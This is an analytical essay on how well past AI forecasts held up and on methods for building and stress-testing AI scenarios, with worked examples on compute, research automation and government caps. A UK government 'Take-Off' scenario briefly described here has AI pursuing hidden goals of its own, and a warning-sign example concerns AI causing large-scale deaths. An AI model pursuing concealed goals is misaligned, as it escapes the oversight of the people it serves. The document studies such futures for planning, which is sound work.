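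METR guessed that AI itself was causing about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, compared with 1.9 times overall. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

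The speed-up was further from what their mathematical model predicted than from their scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. That is a poor result for the model, but it doesn't yet make the scenario a success. The 80% is a guess, and the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. The new dates are also forecasts, for events that haven't happened yet.

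### How trends in AI have held up

AI has several long-running trends that forecasters can extrapolate, and ignoring them has led to large errors. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of growth in spending on the largest training runs with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimated growth of 34–91% a year, while superforecasters expected 6–11% and experts 6–20%. Starting from the superforecasters' figure of $35 million, spending that grew by 11% a year would take about ten years to reach $100 million. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

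In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people made good forecasts of benchmark scores. Most of them had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. The table shows the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Best score around the start of 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
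| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Not all of these forecasters extended trends, and Epoch AI thinks the large miss on Cybench came partly from those who ignored the trend and reasoned that the test was hard. But past trends were a poor guide to revenue. Many respondents expected the combined yearly revenue rate of three leading AI companies to double or triple. It grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion, compared with a median forecast of $16 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

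Time horizons kept growing exponentially, but the growth sped up. METR originally found that they doubled about every seven months. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had cut its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Over two years, time horizons grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months and about 50-fold if they double every 4.25 months, so a forecast that extended the original trend would have been far too low.

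Results for compute have been more mixed. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that total compute was growing mostly on pace, but its best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. A forecaster who measured progress by the size of the largest run might have concluded that AI was stalling.

The trend in AI's own forecasting ability also held. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolated it had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

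Even an accurate trend may not be enough to predict the outcome people care about. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. There may be no such number. They therefore also began to track how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money AI companies make. Choosing the right measure and deciding how it relates to the outcome both took judgment.

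### Forecasts that ran ahead

Some well-known predictions overestimated AI's progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four that failed included computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

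The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and counts a late arrival as a miss. Todd is more forgiving about timing. He writes that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked well. The same prediction could therefore fail the site's test and still look fairly good to Todd. Japan's Delphi surveys also look much better when assessors ignore dates.

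Vague wording makes this worse. The site marks Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. But *AI 2027* predicted that AI in 2025 would function "more like employees", and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate.

More careful forecasters have overshot too. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value that OpenAI reached only in October.

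### Method, knowledge or luck?

Most of the misses in this record have the same cause, so they are weak grounds for ranking trend lines first and panels last. AI improved faster than people expected, and anyone who underestimated it was wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. The four AI questions in the tournament are therefore much weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be. If AI had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would have looked better than Kokotajlo, whatever methods they had used.

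The forecasters also differed in what they knew. *AI 2027* drew on trends, war games, expert advice and experience of working at OpenAI, and no one can tell how much each contributed. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story before he joined OpenAI, so inside knowledge can't explain its success, but one good story by one unusually well-informed person doesn't test scenario writing as a method. Other people published AI scenarios too, and readers are more likely to remember the ones that came true.

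Expertise and method are also hard to separate in the tournament. The experts had volunteered for months of argument on top of their jobs, and about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes risks from AI seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups' different forecasts may reflect who signed up.

Two comparisons avoid most of these problems because they use the same questions. The median of the tournament's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecast, and since the median was calculated from those same forecasts, the gain must come from combining them. The tournament's forecasts failed to beat a simple trend line. This is evidence for extending trends, but only for questions about the next two or three years that have past data to extend.

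Neither comparison isolates the effect of the months of discussion or of writing a scenario, because nobody ran a control group for either.

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

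## Which methods deserve a place in building and stress-testing AI scenarios?

Almost any exercise about the future of AI should include a simple average of privately made forecasts, a few contrasting scenarios and a short list of warning signs with dates. Morphological grids and cross-impact tables are worth only an afternoon, because the case for them rests on logic alone. Role-play is worth more time when a scenario depends on what two or three governments will do. Most published AI scenarios instead rely on many workshops and give few probabilities.

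### How organisations have built AI scenarios

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science asked more than 70 experts to help it imagine AI in 2030. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates that work, describes the original procedure. The team chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The team then tested each outcome against every other and threw out the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

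For the 2026 edition, the office kept these uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, making six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty but didn't estimate how likely the scenarios were. The five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and pursues hidden goals of its own.

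Take-Off is the only scenario with AI that capable, and it also has the lowest possible scores for security and international cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, nobody can tell whether the cause was fast progress, unsafe systems or rivalry between countries. The office also admits that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used, so no scenario combines very capable AI with little use by organisations. It reports that departments have used the first set widely and that demand is regular, which shows that officials like the scenarios but not that policies improved.

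*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), relies less on combinations and more on trends. The team reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and asked a larger expert group to comment. In their four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They thought all four were plausible and gave no probabilities.

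Each scenario also specifies how the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time will change. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, managed tasks that take a person 26 minutes. That length doubles once and then stops growing if progress stalls, and doubles every seven months if progress continues. In the slowing scenario each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating one each takes 10% less time.

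For May 2026, nine months after GPT-5, all four rules give between 52 and 65 minutes. METR's actual result that month, three months after the scenarios were published, was 3.1 hours, which even the accelerating rule would not have reached until early 2027. Hobbs and colleagues had called the curves illustrative and the 10% relatively arbitrary, and their scenarios may still cover the outcome in 2030.

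The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels combined morphological analysis with expert groups modelled on Delphi. Its publication *The future of AI* presents the five resulting scenarios, which run from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, as starting points for testing policies. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) uses the familiar four-scenario grid, with AI progress on one axis and workers' readiness on the other. Delphi can also help to choose which questions to study. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used it to set research priorities for the field, and suggested that researchers try combining data on scientific publications with expert adjustments to produce scenarios.

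*AI 2027* developed one detailed story instead of filling in a grid. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They later added a second branch to also show how events could go better from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and supported the story with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, take-off speed, AI goals and security. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that these forecasts turned it from a "cool story" into a research-based contribution.

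The story's dates and figures let its authors grade it a year later, which would be much harder with a set like the British one. The drawback is that both branches share most of their early assumptions, so a reader who prepares only for those two endings has not considered a world in which progress stalls in 2026.

### Tabletop exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game in which players act out a race to build very advanced AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team invents up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a fixed "technology tree", without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens.

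*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams spied on one another constantly. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. When one bloc was winning the race, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

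These patterns are useful prompts for a scenario writer but weak evidence about the world. The three facilitators who supplied the lessons helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' improvised moves and co-wrote the paper. They also decided how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be in the game, so the finding that success requires cooperation may partly reflect their own views. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and said in 2024 that an evaluation of the game's effect on players was forthcoming.

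Green's role-play experiments offer better support, but only for predicting a single decision. A planner could use his design to predict one decision within a scenario, such as whether two governments would agree to limit AI development. A game that covers ten years of invented technology has no comparable record of accuracy. Role-play is a poor choice when nobody can name the parties or the decision they would face.

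### From 24 combinations to four scenarios

To see how the methods fit together, suppose a government wants to prepare for AI at the end of 2030, and its analysts choose four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Compute growth | Fast (leading companies' AI computing power at least doubles each year) or slow |
| Algorithmic progress | Fast (the computing power needed for a given result at least halves every eight months) or slow |
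| Automation of AI research | AI assists people, does most of the work, or does all of it |
| Government response | No cap, or a cap (the United States and China jointly keep compute growth slow) |

The eight-month threshold matches an estimate cited by Hobbs and colleagues of how quickly algorithms improved between 2012 and 2023. Every exercise should be this precise. The support for this comes from past forecasts, so many of which were worded too vaguely to check.

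The four dimensions make 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. A cap rules out fast compute growth by definition, which leaves 18. Some experts would also remove slow algorithmic progress combined with fully automated research, which would leave 15. They should mark that pair as doubtful instead, because automated researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them.

The case for striking out pairs rests only on logic, and here it doesn't save time. The grid has 30 pairs of values but only 24 combinations, so the analysts could read through the combinations instead. The same was true of the British grid in 2023, which had 40 pairs and 32 combinations. Checking pairs is worthwhile for larger grids, or when a group needs to find out whether its members mean the same thing by "automation".

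A language model can draft the arguments, which saves people much of the writing but leaves the judgment to them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which built scenarios of Earth's future to help astronomers recognise technology on other planets, used the model Claude to write arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. People then scored the pairs from 0 to 3 and kept those that scored at least 2.

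Next, the analysts score how the dimensions influence one another, as in cross-impact balances. Each score in the table also counts against the opposite outcome. The middle value, in which AI does most of the research, neither gives nor receives points.

| Influence | Score |
|---|---|
| Fast algorithmic progress favours fast compute growth, and slow favours slow | 1 |
| A cap favours slow compute growth | 3 |
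| Fast compute growth favours fast algorithmic progress, and slow favours slow | 1 |
| Full automation favours fast algorithmic progress, and mere assistance favours slow | 2 |
| Fast compute growth favours full automation, and slow favours mere assistance | 1 |
| Fast algorithmic progress favours full automation, and slow favours mere assistance | 2 |
| Full automation favours a cap, because it alarms governments, and mere assistance favours no cap | 1 |
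| Fast compute growth favours no cap, because more money is at stake | 2 |

Only three of the 24 combinations are consistent, meaning that no value in them scores lower than an alternative. The next table lists these three first.

| Scenario | Compute | Algorithms | AI research | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Fast | Fast | AI does all of it | No cap |
| Late cap | Slow | Fast | AI does all of it | Cap |
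| Slowdown | Slow | Slow | AI assists | No cap |
| Partial automation | Fast | Fast | AI does most of it | No cap |

The analysts add the fourth scenario themselves. It fails the test because the scores favour full automation, but a country could easily spend several years with partial automation before reaching that point. The scenario differs from take-off only in its level of automation, so if a policy works under partial automation and fails in a take-off, full automation must be the reason. The British set doesn't allow this kind of comparison at the top of its scale.

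This step also has only logical support. It is most useful when experts disagree about how developments affect one another, because it makes them state where they disagree. A team that already agrees on the main influences can skip it and choose scenarios that differ in ways that matter to the decision.

### Asking for probabilities twice

The analysts now need probabilities, which most published AI scenarios leave out. They privately ask a panel of experts to estimate the chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2030, the chance of a cap by then if it does, the chance of a cap by then if it doesn't, and the overall chance of a cap by then.

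Suppose the median answers are 50%, 30%, 10% and 35%. The first three imply that the overall chance of a cap is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

The panel's overall estimate of 35% contradicts its other estimates, since it is higher than the chance of a cap in either case. The facilitator reports the contradiction without saying which figure to change, and circulates everyone's reasons anonymously. In the second round, the panel raises the chance of a cap after full automation to 40% and lowers the overall chance to 25%. The figures now agree, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

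A group's figures can contradict each other even when no panellist was confused. Suppose one panellist gives full automation an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that a cap follows, while another gives 20% and 10%. Their averages are 50% and 30%, which imply a 15% chance that both happen. But the first panellist's own figures imply 40% and the second's 2%, which average 21%. The facilitator should therefore check each person's answers separately, work out that person's probability for every outcome, and average those probabilities.

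The second-round figures divide the future into four parts.

| | Cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does all AI research** | 20% | 30% |
| **It does not** | 5% | 45% |

None of the four scenarios covers the 5%, a cap that comes before full automation. The consistency test excluded it largely because the table included only one influence favouring a cap, alarm at full automation. A serious accident or an election could also produce one. Since some people would want governments to act before full automation, the analysts should add an "early cap" scenario in which compute and algorithms advance slowly and AI does most of the research.

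The take-off story must be less likely than 30%, because that figure covers every future with full automation and no cap, including those with slow compute growth.

This step has the best experimental support in the sequence, although most of the experiments used almanac questions or events a few months away. Averaging estimates reliably helps. Exchanging reasons usually adds a little more, but it barely changed anyone's view of AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If panellists won't write down their reasons, the organisers should skip the second round and average the first-round estimates, but they should still check for contradictions, which takes minutes.

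### Conditional trees and early signs

A forecast for 2030 is little help in 2027 unless people know which events would change it. Conditional trees are a way to identify those events. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant outcome, then asks which earlier event with at least a 10% chance of happening would change that probability most. The expert gives a new probability assuming the event has happened, and they repeat the process for later dates.

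In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this with 21 experts and three superforecasters, using human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as the distant outcome. They interviewed the participants for about an hour each and turned their suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk.

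McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If U is the distant outcome and C the early event, the value is

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

D is a standard measure of the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

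Dividing by the value of learning the final answer itself gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

In the AI example, the panel gives full automation a 50% chance. The table compares two possible warning signs.

| Early event | Chance of event | Full automation if it happens | Full automation if it does not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, AI completes a month-long research project alone | 50% | 80% | 20% | 28% |
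| By the end of 2027, a leading company dismisses all its researchers | 2% | 99% | 49% | 2% |

The second event would almost settle the question, but it will probably not happen, and the panel would learn very little from its absence. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events like this one, and the formula corrects for that.

The interviews produced better questions than forecasting websites did. Of the 13 interview questions in the comparison, nine scored higher than all ten popular website questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times more informative on average (p = 0.025). Even the best one, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and the response being ineffective, removed only about 6% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best website question.

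The result is about informativeness, not accuracy. It rests on eight people's quick guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody will know until about 2030 whether those guesses were right. The full procedure took a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. A team can skip the interviews if it already has good warning signs, or if nobody will be responsible for watching for such signs.

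It also matters whom the analysts ask. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics and people worried about AI looked for events that would change their minds. The worried group mostly chose events related to alignment, meaning whether AI systems act as people intend. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real demonstrations of harm. A list drawn up by one group could therefore contain no event that would change the other group's minds.

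For the example, the analysts might settle on three signs.

| Check on | Sign | Scenarios it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | AI has completed a month-long research project alone | Take-off, late cap |
| 31 December 2027 | Leading companies' AI computing power has less than doubled in a year | Slowdown, either cap |
| 30 June 2028 | The United States and China have agreed to inspect each other's data centres | Late cap, early cap |

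Each sign needs a planned response and a date, so that its absence by then also counts as evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose similar triggers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. They say planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or largely automates more than half of AI research.

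### Changing one assumption

The analysts can test whether each of the five scenarios stays consistent when they change a single assumption. In the take-off scenario, full automation adds 1 point in favour of a cap and fast compute growth adds 2 points against it, so governments do nothing. If the analysts raise the first score from 1 to 3, the points favour a cap by 3 to 2 and take-off is no longer consistent. The late cap and slowdown scenarios both remain consistent.

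The take-off scenario therefore depends on governments' alarm being no stronger than the pressure to keep building. Take-off could still be likely, because the scores are guesses and governments can take years to respond, but the analysts should do more work on how the alarm and the pressure compare. Two governments and perhaps a few companies would negotiate any cap, so a role-play like Green's suits the question better than another round of scoring. The analysts could run ten role-plays of the negotiation and count how many end in a cap. If most do, they should ask the panel to reconsider its 40%.

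The argument for testing a scenario this way is purely logical. The test takes a few minutes once someone has written down the scores. If the scenarios have no scores, a team can still ask how each one would change if its most convenient assumption were false. In the OECD's case, someone might have asked whether progress could already be faster than the accelerating rule allowed. Testing an assumption is useful only if it could affect the decision.

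### One policy in five futures

Suppose the government proposes that specialists spend six months reviewing each new frontier model before the public can use it. The analysts ask how the review would work in each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|
| Slowdown | It works, though the delays bring little benefit |
| Partial automation | It works at first, then models arrive faster than reviewers can test them |
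| Take-off | It fails, because companies already use newer models internally before a review ends |
| Late cap | It fails until the cap begins, then works |
| Early cap | It works, and reviewers have time to improve their tests |

Comparing partial automation with take-off shows that reviews before public release come too late if AI is already doing research inside the company. The government could instead require a shorter review before internal use and let reviewers order a pause.

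Whether this change is worth making depends on how likely take-off is. Suppose the change costs 10 units in every scenario and prevents a loss of 100 in a take-off, with no benefit elsewhere. It is worth making if the chance of take-off is above 10%. The panel gave 30% to the broader group of futures that includes take-off, and the change would still be worthwhile if take-off itself had half that chance. The government therefore doesn't need a precise forecast, but it does need to rule out a chance as low as 3%, which it can't do using scenarios without probabilities.

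Some policies also change how likely an event is. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether anything they do would alter it. The panel should therefore answer its questions twice, once assuming the government adopts the policy and once assuming it doesn't. The British office left UK government action out of its scenarios so that departments could add and compare their own policies.

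The office also recommends testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that should work but fails, a trend that should continue but stops, and an event that nobody expected. In one of its examples, which fits the review policy well, officials agree on safety checks with the companies, then find that no set of checks can cover everything a general-purpose AI can do. The policy would then fail in all five scenarios. The table above could never reveal this because it is based on the assumption that reviewers know what to look for. A third exercise, "backcasting", starts from a future the government wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

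The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own use. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, and examined the effects on patients, staff and the care system. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios in which it is. This saved effort and was reasonable given recent progress, but it left out futures in which hospitals reorganise around AI that then falls short of expectations, which could be an expensive mistake.

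Testing a policy against several futures has some experimental support, mainly from the fishery experiment by Gong and colleagues, but there is much less evidence that it improves organisations' results. The test still costs little compared with most policies. Officials can skip it when they could reverse the decision within a few months at little cost.

### When AI moves faster than the exercise

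Critics have a strong argument that elaborate procedures are too slow for AI. The Government Office for Science consulted experts between April and September 2023 and outlined its first scenarios that year, but it did not publish the full *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* until April 2025. It published a new set in June 2026. By the office's own figures, the length of software task that AI could complete half the time had risen 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. McCaslin and colleagues spent 17 months on their project and published it ten months later. An expert who had only followed the news during those months might have given better advice.

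Time spent on procedure also delays results. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, and that events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend if some leaders of AI companies are right about the next few years. They want analysts to track several imperfect measures continuously, more as financial traders do.

Different parts of an exercise go out of date at different speeds. When the British office reviewed its five uncertainties after nearly three years, it kept them almost unchanged but rewrote all the evidence and every scenario. The office was judging its own work, so this is weak evidence that the list was right. It does suggest that a team can build its grid once and then update only the probabilities and warning signs. In the AI example, a new METR result might change the panel's 50% estimate for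 full automation, but a six-month review would still fail in a take-off for the same reason.

A first version need not take long. A language model could draft the influence scores overnight, as long as people check them. Ten experts could give their probabilities in the morning, and officials could run a policy through the scenarios in the afternoon. The experts could then repeat their forecasts every month in a few minutes. The longer procedures make more sense for decisions with lasting effects, such as a treaty or a power station, where a few months' delay does less harm than a mistake that takes twenty years to undo.

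Faster updates help only if someone can act on them. If the length of projects AI can handle doubles every four months, it will grow from one week to eight during a year-long government consultation. Officials therefore need to agree on the response before the warning sign appears.
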